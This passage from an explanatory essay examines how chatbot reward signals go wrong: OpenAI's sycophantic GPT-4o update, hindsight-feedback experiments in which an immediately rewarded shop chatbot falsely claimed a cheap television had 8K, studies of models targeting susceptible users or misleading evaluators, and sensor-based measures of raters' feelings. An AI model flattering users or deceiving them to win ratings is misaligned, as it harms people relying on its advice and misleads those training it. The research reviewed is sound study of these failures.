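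$$0.9 \times (-0.3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.17$$

and training reduces flattery. With three-tenths on thumbs, the total is

$$0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 1 = +0.09$$

and training increases it. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's account gives no weights. Nor does it isolate the effect of the thumbs. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says that changes to memory and other features, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may also have contributed.

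Before release, the model's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. But the company judged their reactions partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would be expected to do well on that measure. None of the evaluations required for release tested for sycophancy.

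Some of the expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Defenders of felt reactions could cite the episode, since the testers' impression was more accurate than the user data even though they couldn't fully explain it. But the testers were specialists who knew OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour and had spent a long time with the model. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably also expressed a feeling, and that feeling was misleading. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy either, and some were more worried about tone and style.

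OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block a release over problems with behaviour, even when users' ratings were good. It also promised more hands-on testing and a trial phase for volunteers. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't say how it would measure that, and using a chatbot for a month can change what satisfies people.

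Average ratings can also conceal harm to a minority. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) summarises an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when it could detect their traits. Most users would see nothing wrong with such a model. The same paper cites Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead the people evaluating it.

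### Judging advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who rate advice immediately are rating what they expect to happen if they follow it. The chatbot can influence that expectation, so training on such ratings rewards it for making people optimistic. A developer could try to prevent this by asking for the judgement later.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two values. The foresight value of a conversation is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe at the end of it. The hindsight value is the benefit expected from the actual state of the world, or from a model of the world that the conversation hasn't influenced:

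$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{person's belief}}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{world model}}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world and $U$ is the benefit to the person, given what they go on to do. A false claim can raise the first value by changing what the person believes, but it can change the second only by changing what they do.

The researchers tested the idea mainly in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and asks a chatbot which of three options has it. The chatbot can see the specifications and the customer can't. If the customer buys nothing, the utility is 0. If the product lacks the required feature, it is −1. Otherwise it is

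$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price of any suitable option}}{\text{price paid}}$$

In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and wants to pay as little as possible.

| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 |
| Television A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it turns out to lack 8K |

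A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice. The customer believed it and bought B, expecting a utility of 1. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

The measure produces some odd results. Paying ten times too much for a suitable television scores 0.1, which is better than buying nothing, and a useless purchase gets the same penalty whether it was cheap or expensive. But the measure gives a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction, which most studies of preference data lack.

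### What hindsight training changed

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied all the training feedback instead of people. It played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two shops' chatbots. It gave immediate feedback straight after the conversations, and hindsight feedback after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of consultation. Both conditions used verbal judgements from the same judge, so the experiment isolates timing much better than the episodes at Meta and OpenAI do.

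With Llama 2 7B as the chatbot, immediate feedback led to satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18, which is much higher than −0.71 but only modestly above the 0 a customer would score by never buying anything.

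Training on hindsight also improved utility when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. A chatbot trained with hindsight only in the shop became somewhat more truthful on other tasks. Its average score on one set of tests for false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered the score to 0.43. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed much less, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and rising to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

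Two hundred people then tried versions of Llama 3 8B trained in each way, with ten people using each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to keep the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
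|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings were not significantly related to utility.

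The differences are large, but the 200 participants don't amount to 200 independent observations. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so everyone who asked the same question of the same version in the same scenario read the same answer. The participants also had an assigned requirement and weren't spending their own money, and their regret was a judgement about a television they hadn't really bought.

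It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from hindsight and how much from information. In the shop, the outcome is a fact about the product that was already in the specifications, so a rater who could read them before rating the chatbot might have caught the same lie without any purchase. For advice of this kind, careful fact-checking may work as well as waiting. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when nobody could look up the answer beforehand, as with advice on whether to confront a colleague, but Liang and colleagues didn't test such cases.

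Hindsight also does not show what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently. In the main version of the method, the judge learned only about the product it had bought. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, priced at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The utility was 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81, but the judge saw only that the dishwasher met the requirement. Customers who bought nothing received no further information either, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been rated lower for it.

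### Slow outcomes and bad luck

Using real outcomes would avoid some of these problems, but developers would have to wait for them. Liang and colleagues prove that the error in people's judgements shrinks exponentially as they see more of what follows. It can still shrink slowly. If each month matters 10% less than the one before, the months after the first year still carry more than a quarter of the total weight ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$). The developer will probably have replaced the model that recommended a career change by the time the user knows whether the change was wise.

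Outcomes also have many causes besides the advice. The tenant's letter may fail because the landlord is stubborn, and a foolish investment may pay off. Suppose that advice X works for 60% of people and advice Y for 50%, and that a developer compares one person who followed X with one who followed Y. X succeeds and Y fails in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of such pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the other 50%, both succeed or both fail. So when the outcomes differ, the comparison favours the worse advice 40% of the time.

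This kind of error is less dangerous than flattery because luck doesn't systematically favour either piece of advice, so with enough pairs the reward model will learn that X is better. Luck biases the data only when it is correlated with the advice, for example if it is mostly people with understanding landlords who choose to send the politer letter. Randomly assigning users to versions of a chatbot would remove that correlation.

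Neither more data nor randomisation helps when people can't recognise a bad outcome. For example, some Claude users still approved of conversations that had led them to false beliefs.

### When the simulation is wrong

Simulating outcomes removes the wait for real ones, and a developer can run the same advice many times to average out luck. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes and so gains nothing by deceiving it. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes for its own training, utility was still positive, at 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator.

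The argument covers deception but not another form of over-optimisation. If a simulator wrongly predicts that quitting a job usually works out well, a chatbot can earn a high reward by recommending it to everyone, without making a false claim. The shop's table of specifications limited such errors, but no comparable table exists for most personal decisions people discuss with chatbots.

The simulated person can be wrong as well as the simulated world. Liang and colleagues checked their judge on ten scenarios, each with 30 human participants. It preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to be reassuring, because a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. Comparing the judge with the majority also hides how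 much individuals disagreed.

Larger tests of simulated users, all from 2026, are less favourable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model compared it with what the customer had written. The simulation was accurate for people who went on to buy. For those who didn't, 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones. The simulated customers were also weighing up the offer in 40.1% of messages, compared with 21.9% for the real customers.

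Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it less eager overall, but it was then too reluctant when it played the buyers, and the difference between the groups hardly changed. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real customers 45%. A sales chatbot trained on these simulated customers would learn to overestimate how well pressure works.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback. This bias would cancel out in comparisons if it were the same for every response, but the errors aren't uniform. Chen found them mainly among people who didn't buy, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that testing with simulated users overstated AI agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated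 it on the hardest ones.

Predicting what a particular person will like may be harder still. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted whether users of a research tool would be satisfied with its personalised output. The models had the same background information as the users, but did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Learning from the user's next message

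Other researchers have looked for hindsight in real conversations, where users often reveal what was wrong with a response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a longer answer, and complains. The method works out how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had already seen the complaint. Suppose that a word had a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.2 with the complaint in view. Its training signal is

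$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} \approx -1.10$$

and the model becomes less likely to use that word in such answers. Words that the complaint makes more likely get a positive signal.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a separate model reads the user's next message, or the output of a tool such as a computer program, and writes a hint about how the response could have been better. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also uses the word "hindsight", but to mean giving more weight to an AI agent's actions when they are followed by success at a task, which doesn't require a person to judge anything.

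Feedback from the next user message or tool result suits cases in which consequences appear quickly. When a program crashes within seconds, the user or the tool reports the error. With personal advice, the user usually replies before acting on it, so the reply is still immediate feedback, and a user who has just been flattered may reply with thanks. To get a hindsight judgement from real users, a developer would have to ask them again after they had acted, for example by sending a letter or talking to a friend. Many wouldn't answer, and those who did might not be typical.

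## How raters' feelings could be measured

A developer could record how people feel while they read a chatbot's advice, instead of contacting them weeks after they have taken it. That would be worth doing if the feeling predicted something the verbal score didn't, such as whether the person would later regret following the advice. Researchers have tried measuring feelings with questions, cameras, skin sensors, eye-trackers and brain recordings. Many of their participants were watching films, games or robots, and only a few studies have involved text or images from AI models.

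### Questions about feelings

The cheapest way to measure raters' feelings is to ask them. On the Self-Assessment Manikin, which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang evaluated in 1994, people choose one cartoon figure from a row that runs from frowning to smiling, for valence, and another from a row that runs from sleepy to agitated, for arousal. The Affect Grid, which James Russell and colleagues published in 1989, collects both ratings with one mark on a nine-by-nine grid. Someone who feels content and calm after reading a response might mark the square for a valence of 7 and an arousal of 3.

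Bradley and Lang found that the cartoon figures gave much the same results as a longer questionnaire. But there is no independent record of how a person feels, so agreement between the two can't show that either is accurate.

A rater can answer in a few seconds, so a developer could ask before and after every response. Subtracting the first rating corrects for mood but leaves the noise in both ratings. If the two ratings are equally variable and equally reliable, the reliability of the change is

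$$\frac{\rho - c}{1 - c}$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of each rating and $c$ is the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $c = 0.6$, the change has a reliability of 0.5. An answer about a tax form may hardly affect anyone's mood, so the two ratings will be more alike. If $c$ rises to 0.75, the reliability of the change falls to 0.2, and 80% of the variation in it is noise. The developer would need many raters per response to find a small effect.

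Raters may also report the feeling they think the researcher expects. The other instruments record continuously and don't require raters to answer questions, but their readings are harder to interpret.

### Faces

A webcam is enough to record a rater's face. OpenFace, a free program, estimates in each frame how the head is turned and how strongly certain facial muscles are moving, such as those that raise the corners of the lips. Inferring what the rater feels from these movements is much harder.

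"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered", a 2019 paper by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, reviewed evidence on how often people make the expected face when they feel each of six emotions, and how often they make it when they don't. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating. The meaning of an expression also varies with culture and situation. A program that labelled raters as angry whenever they scowled would therefore miss most of their anger and sometimes mistake concentration for anger.

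A system can learn directly which facial expressions go with approval, without naming emotions. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) tried this with visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, who trained a software agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed keys to give praise or criticism while a camera filmed them. The researchers kept the data from 498 of the 561 visitors. They trained a neural network on two-second clips, centred on each key press, to tell from the face alone whether the feedback was positive or negative. They then tested it on people whose clips had not been used in training.

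| What the researchers added | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 50% |
| Telling visitors that their expressions would also train the agent | 70% | 51% |
| A leaderboard of scores from family or friends | 73% | 50% |
| Both | 78% | 51% |

The network was most accurate for the group that was competing and trying to use facial expressions. A deliberate expression is closer to a key press than to an involuntary reaction, so the 66% is probably a better estimate of the accuracy a developer could get with raters who are reading quietly.

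The researchers then trained new agents on the recorded sessions, with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In the first three groups, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the correct sequence of praise and criticism.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, without asking them to teach it or to make faces. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. A network learned from the recordings to predict which event had just happened.

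The test was to rank the three events from best to worst using faces alone. Six of the researchers tried it first, with the objects on the screen disguised. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and only one of the six did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on new recordings of the same 17 people.

The network also worked to some extent on people it had not been trained on. Ten of them watched a taxi that adjusted its behaviour to their faces as it drove, and in nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi moving at random would have. Cui and colleagues also applied a version trained only on the taxi game to people watching videos of a robot sorting cans from other objects. They ranked eight of the robot's attempts by combining the facial reactions of 14 observers, and this ranking correlated at 0.70 with the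 true one. But the observers in both tasks had nothing else to attend to and had money at stake, so their faces were probably easier to read than those of someone checking an answer about tax.

Researchers have also used facial expressions to train a generative model. In "Learning via Social Awareness" (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues filmed people looking at an AI model's sketches, then adjusted the model to produce sketches that should cause more positive expressions. People rated the new sketches more highly. This shows that facial expressions can help improve a model's output, but not that they are more useful than asking people which sketches they like. "Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring" (2026) uses students' expressions to adjust a chatbot tutor's prompt, which changes the tutor's next reply without training the model on the student's reaction.

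### Skin, heart and facial muscles

Sensors on the body can detect reactions that a camera misses. Electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active. Chest electrodes or a wristband measure heart rate. Researchers usually quantify a reaction by comparing the reading after an event with the level just before it.

Erika Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies of such measures in "Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?" (2018). Many of the measures changed when people felt an emotion, but the pattern of changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another. The results for any one emotion also varied considerably between studies.

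In *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026), participants watched video clips meant to cause different emotions. For most, skin conductance peaked after the clips for disgust and excitement, while heart rate stayed nearly constant. A jump in a rater's skin conductance would therefore suggest that something in a response had stirred them, but it wouldn't show whether they liked it.

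Skin conductance is also slow, usually starting to rise one to three seconds after the event that caused it. By then, someone who reads four words a second has read another four to twelve words and is often in the next sentence.

Facial muscle activity is more informative about valence. Facial electromyography uses electrodes on the skin to detect muscles tensing too faintly for a camera to see. In 2003 Jeff Larsen, Catherine Norris and John Cacioppo found that activity in the muscle that draws the brows together rose with unpleasant material and fell with pleasant material. The muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth followed valence less closely. But the brow muscle also tenses during mental effort, so an excellent but difficult explanation might produce the same reading as an unpleasant one. Someone also has to attach the electrodes to each rater's face, which is practical for a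 small laboratory study but not for a workforce labelling hundreds of thousands of responses at home.

### Gaze

An eye-tracker estimates where on the screen a person is looking. The software records each pause on a word as a fixation, and the durations of these fixations add up to the total reading time for that word. These times measure attention, but a reader may linger on a sentence because it is beautiful, confusing or wrong.

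Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot responses, rated each response and chose between them. Each person evaluated 30 of 360 pairs. On average, people spent about 0.2 standard deviations longer per word on responses that the original dataset marked as rejected. If the differences are normally distributed, the rejected response would have taken longer per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

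This small difference may not reflect preference. The preferred responses were longer, and people may skim long texts. By a rough estimate from the published figures, picking the longer response would match the dataset's label in about 70% of pairs, more often than using reading time would. The labels also came from the people who built the original dataset, so the analysis compares one group's eye movements with another group's choices.

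Eye-tracking usually requires special equipment, and a developer can't track the eyes of everyone whose preferences are already in a dataset. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, avoided both problems by using models that predict, from the text alone, how long a typical reader would look at each word. They gave these predictions to a reward model along with the text. With one version of Llama 3, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on 416 held-out pairs and from 54.7% to 62.3% on 364 pairs from a second dataset. On a separate benchmark, a reward model based on Mistral improved from 41.2% to 60.5%, but this gain looks more impressive than it is because the starting point was worse than guessing.

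The gaze features in these reward models are predicted from the words, so they can't contain anything about how a particular rater reacted to them. They may still help, because the models that predict gaze had learned from real readers which words tend to hold attention. However, each reward model was compared with the same model without gaze features, so some of the gain might have come from the extra trainable layers.

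*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes spreading each word's gaze features over neighbouring words, on the theory that this is closer to how people process text. It also describes a 2025 study in which gaze features made training more efficient without changing final performance. *EyeMulator* (2025) used eye-tracking data from 27 programmers to steer code-writing models towards the parts of a program that people look at. These studies, too, use gaze as a guide to what matters in a text, not to how anyone felt about it.

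Two studies tracked the eye movements of people making judgements. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) links these movements to which of two images people preferred and how sure they were. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also recorded mouse movements while people read chatbots' answers. Mouse movements are more practical to record than eye movements, because desktop users already have a mouse.

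### Brain responses to errors

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can detect changes within a fraction of a second, much faster than skin conductance, but many of the responses it detects don't show whether a feeling is good or bad. For example, *The Study of Human Preference Based on Integrated Analysis* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that a late brain response was larger both for items people liked and for items they disliked.

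The error-related potential has a clearer direction. It is a brief change in brain activity after a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. It usually appears within about half a second, and the person doesn't have to press anything or decide to react.

To turn this response into a reward, researchers first record people watching a robot that sometimes makes errors. They filter out electrical noise, cut the recording into short windows that start when the robot acts, and label each window according to whether the robot made an error. A classifier learns to distinguish the two kinds of window. Given a new window, it outputs a probability $p$ that the person noticed an error. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used the reward

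$$r = 1 - p$$

so an action with a 20% probability of error earned 0.8 and one with a 90% probability earned 0.1. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), the formula was

$$r = 0.5 - p$$

which gives +0.3 and −0.4 for the same actions. The two formulas always differ by 0.5. If every attempt lasts equally long, the difference has no effect on which behaviour is best. But if an attempt ends when the robot succeeds, the first formula gives the robot a reason to delay, because every extra step earns something.

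Both papers used EEG recordings from the same 12 people and, for each person, tested a classifier trained on the other 11. In the first paper, accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely above chance. The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. By the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when the reward included the EEG signal, compared with 54% with a detailed reward designed by hand and 0% when it was rewarded only for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

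In the second paper, which used longer training, the arm succeeded 22% of the time without EEG. Adding the EEG signal with a weight of 0.3 raised this to 37%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14% and made the arm overcautious. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 in the first setting and got the best results with 0.7. The right weight apparently depends on the task and the reward formula, so a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

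However, the EEG came from an earlier experiment in which people watched a different robot, not the simulated arm. The researchers replayed the recordings during training. For the replayed signal to help, the recordings must have been matched to the arm's behaviour, for instance by playing a response to an error whenever the arm made one, but none of the three works explains how. The results show that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as a decoded brain response, but they don't show that people watching this arm would have produced such a signal.

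Responses to errors in text are harder to time than responses to a robot's movement, which has a definite start. A reader may reach a false statement at any moment and realise that it is false two sentences later. Serious errors may also be rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that 5 of 100 statements are wrong, and that a classifier catches 80% of errors but also flags 20% of correct statements. It would flag 4 errors and 19 correct statements, so only 4 of its 23 flags (17%) would mark real errors. It would also miss any error that the reader doesn't notice, because the reader wouldn't show a response to it.

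### Satisfaction with images

Two studies from 2026 tested EEG with generative AI. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues asked ten people to look at AI-generated images and press a button to say whether they were satisfied. Each person wore a cap with 64 electrodes and saw 130 images, each shown after the request for it. The researchers then tried to predict which button each person would press, using a classifier on two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the press.

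The best classifier was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it beat chance for all ten people. It was most accurate between one and two seconds before the press, which suggests that it wasn't simply detecting preparation to move a finger. But the researchers had removed images that a person rated differently the second time. Those were probably the images people were least sure about, so accuracy on an ordinary set would be lower. Zhang and colleagues also say that performance is still limited for people the classifier hasn't been calibrated on. Each person's session took about an hour and a half, so some 15 hours of sessions produced at most 1,000 usable examples.

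The researchers then had a second AI model step in whenever the classifier estimated that the viewer was unsatisfied with an image. The second model compared the image with the request and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced a new image, up to five times. Five people evaluated the results. With GPT-4o's image generator, they were satisfied with 65% of first images and 92% of final ones. For six other generators, satisfaction rose by between 11 and 41 percentage points.

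The study doesn't show how much the EEG contributed, because it compared the final images only with the first ones. One request was for seven ice cubes and three coins, and a model that can count might correct that picture without being told that anyone was dissatisfied. A fair comparison would give every image the same number of revisions, or revise images chosen at random.

The EEG could plausibly serve as a signal to stop. If viewers like 65 of 100 first images and the classifier is 80% accurate on both kinds, it accepts 52 good images and 7 bad ones. It sends back the other 41, including 13 good ones. Pressing a button would lead to fewer mistakes, but the system is meant for people who can't easily press one, such as those with motor neurone disease. Reproducing the button press is valuable in itself for them, but not for a paid rater who has just pressed the button.

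The signal the classifier detects may also be closer to a judgement than to a feeling. The viewers were checking whether a picture matched a request, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of that match.

### Workload and agreement in conversation

*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers trained on simple laboratory tasks would work in conversation. The pilot study had four participants, two for workload and two for agreement, and each classifier was specific to one person.

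For workload, two men alternated between mental subtraction and rest. The classifiers distinguished subtraction from rest with accuracies of 67.8% and 81.0%, where anything above 54.1% was better than chance. Each man then took part in a ten-round spelling contest run by a voice chatbot, with words that ranged from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". One man's estimated workload rose steadily over the rounds. The other's rose until about the seventh round and then fell, with no statistically significant overall trend. The researchers suggest that he gave up when the words became too hard. Because difficulty rose with time, tiredness could also explain some of the increase in the first man's workload.

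For agreement, the other two men watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. The classifiers distinguished good jumps from bad ones with accuracies of 67.4% and 64.1%, against a threshold of 56.2%. In the conversation, a chatbot completed sentences with words that were expected, less expected or jarring, such as "mold" as the taste of a soup. The classifier's output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to the important words, so the researchers didn't analyse it statistically.

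The fluctuations may have arisen because the classifier was trained on single events at known times and then applied to continuous speech. A surprising word also differs from a bad move, because a chatbot can surprise someone with a correct fact or a good joke. A signal of surprise could therefore penalise some of its best responses.

Workload would also be difficult to use as a reward, because a demanding answer may be badly written or may explain something difficult well. Workload measurements could still help a developer identify when raters are tired, but they would then measure the rater's state more than their reaction to a response.

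### Whether a reading adds anything

A signal that is more accurate than chance is worth collecting only if it also has incremental validity, meaning that adding it to the rater's verbal score improves the prediction of some later outcome.

Suppose that the verbal score correlates at 0.4 with how satisfied people are with the advice a month later. It then explains 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in satisfaction. Suppose also that a sensor reading correlates at 0.3 with the same outcome. Together they explain

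$$R^2 = \frac{0.4^2 + 0.3^2 - 2(0.4)(0.3)c}{1 - c^2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the score and the reading. If $c$ is 0.2, the total is 21%, so the sensor adds five percentage points. If $c$ is 0.75, the total is still 16%, and the sensor adds nothing. It predicts satisfaction equally well in both cases, but in the second, everything useful in the reading is already in the score.

Many of the systems are trained to maximize $c$. If a classifier is trained to predict when people press the "satisfied" button, its creators count every disagreement as a mistake. A classifier that matched the presses perfectly would give no new information to anyone who already had them. Some disagreements might reveal a doubt that the person didn't report, but only a later outcome could distinguish those from noise.

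| Signal | What it had to predict | Why the result can't show added information |
|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors' faces | The visitors' own key presses | Explicit feedback was the standard |
| Taxi observers' faces | Events with known rewards | Nobody compared the faces with observers' ratings |
| Gaze predicted from text | Existing preference labels | It contained no rater's reaction |
| EEG from robot observers | Whether the robot had made an error | Nobody compared the EEG with observers' ratings |
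| EEG from image viewers | The viewers' own button presses | Explicit feedback was the standard |
| EEG during conversation | Conditions in simple laboratory tasks | There was no later outcome |

No published study of AI responses appears to have shown that measuring raters' feelings predicts a later outcome better than their verbal scores alone. The closest positive result is from the brain scans that forecast crowdfunding when people's own ratings didn't, but that outcome was the popularity of films among strangers. The taxi experiment had an objective outcome, but the observers knew what each event was worth and could have reported it, so a camera could not have added any information.

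Existing data could support part of the test. The eye-tracking study of chatbot responses also recorded skin conductance and the readers' ratings and choices. Researchers could check whether the sensor readings differ between responses that received the same rating. They would still need to know what happened to someone who relied on the responses.

The shopping experiment on hindsight feedback would be a better setting, because people gave similar ratings to an honest and a dishonest chatbot before they learned whether their purchases were suitable. A researcher could record people's faces or skin conductance while they read the advice, then check whether the readings predicted a bad purchase among people who had given the same rating. The readings might well fail to predict this, because a customer who fully believes that the cheap television has 8K resolution has no reason to feel uneasy.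 A sensor could help only if some customers had doubts that their ratings did not reflect.

Such a test would need more people than most of the EEG studies had. A researcher needs about 120 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 16% to 21% of the variation explained, and about 320 for an improvement from 16% to 18%. Repeated readings from the same person count for less, and the researcher should make the final comparison on raters whose data was not used in training. The test should also ask raters for simple ratings of valence and arousal, because a sensor that predicts no better than those two ratings would not be worth its cost.

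## How several signals could be combined in one reward model

A sensor that passed this test would give the developer a second number for each response, but a reward model has to produce a single score. Some people think no single signal should be the target. People who judge an answer can overlook how it made them feel, and people who report their feelings can favour flattery, so using both signals might correct some of the errors in each.

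Suppose someone notices that a mole on their arm has changed shape and started to bleed. They ask a chatbot whether seeing a doctor can wait until after a three-week holiday. The accurate answer is no, which they don't want to hear. The table gives invented scores for three possible replies, where higher is better.

| Reply | Judgement | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt: this could be skin cancer, so see a doctor before you leave | 2 | −2 |
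| Gentle: the same advice, adding that many such moles turn out to be harmless | 1.8 | −1 |
| Reassuring: it's almost certainly nothing and can wait | 0 | 1 |

### Two measurements of the same quantity

Combining signals works best when they measure the same thing. Suppose two doctors independently score a reply's accuracy, and neither tends to score too high or too low. The first doctor's errors have a variance of 1 and the second's have a variance of 4. The most precise weighted average gives each score a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, which here means weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The variance of the combined score is

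$$0.8^2 \times 1 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8$$

so even the less reliable doctor helps. A simple average would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the second doctor.

The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If they correlated at 0.5, perhaps because both doctors learned from the same textbook, the best weight for the second doctor would be zero.

No weighting removes a bias that both doctors share. If each overrates confident replies by half a point, the combined score for those replies is also half a point too high, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. For example, the average of the ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected would still have been higher for the sycophantic AI.

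### When the weights decide what matters

A developer could apply the formula for combining two measurements of one quantity to judgement and feeling, even though they are different quantities. If judgement has an error variance of 1 and feeling has one of 4, the gentle reply about the mole scores highest, at 1.24, ahead of the blunt reply at 1.2 and the reassuring one at 0.2. Suppose the developer then buys a better sensor and hires less careful raters, and the two variances swap. The reassuring reply now scores highest, at 0.8, while the gentle one scores −0.44. The mole is as dangerous as before, and the top reply has changed only because feeling is now measured more accurately than judgement.

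The weights on the scores set how much accuracy the developer will give up for a given gain in comfort. Statistical methods can make each score more precise, but they can't determine what the weights should be.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, derived a formula for platforms that rank content by several behaviours, and it makes the value choice explicit. They call a behaviour value-faithful if users do it more often with items they value more. Without manipulation by content producers, the best weight for behaviour $j$ is

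$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{value-faithfulness}_j}{\text{variance}_j}$$

If likes are three times as value-faithful as clicks, but predictions of likes have six times the variance, clicks should get twice the weight of likes. To use the formula, a platform must first decide what counts as value. Milli, Pierson and Garg chose the value a user would place on an item after reflection. A platform that chose immediate pleasure could use the same formula and get different weights.

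### Four designs and one unwelcome answer

A developer can add the signals together, maximise one while keeping another above a minimum, train a separate reward model on each, or keep one out of training and use it only to flag problems. These designs treat the replies about the mole differently.

| Design | Reply it favours | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Blunt if feeling has a weight below about 0.17, reassuring if above 0.47, otherwise gentle | The weight |
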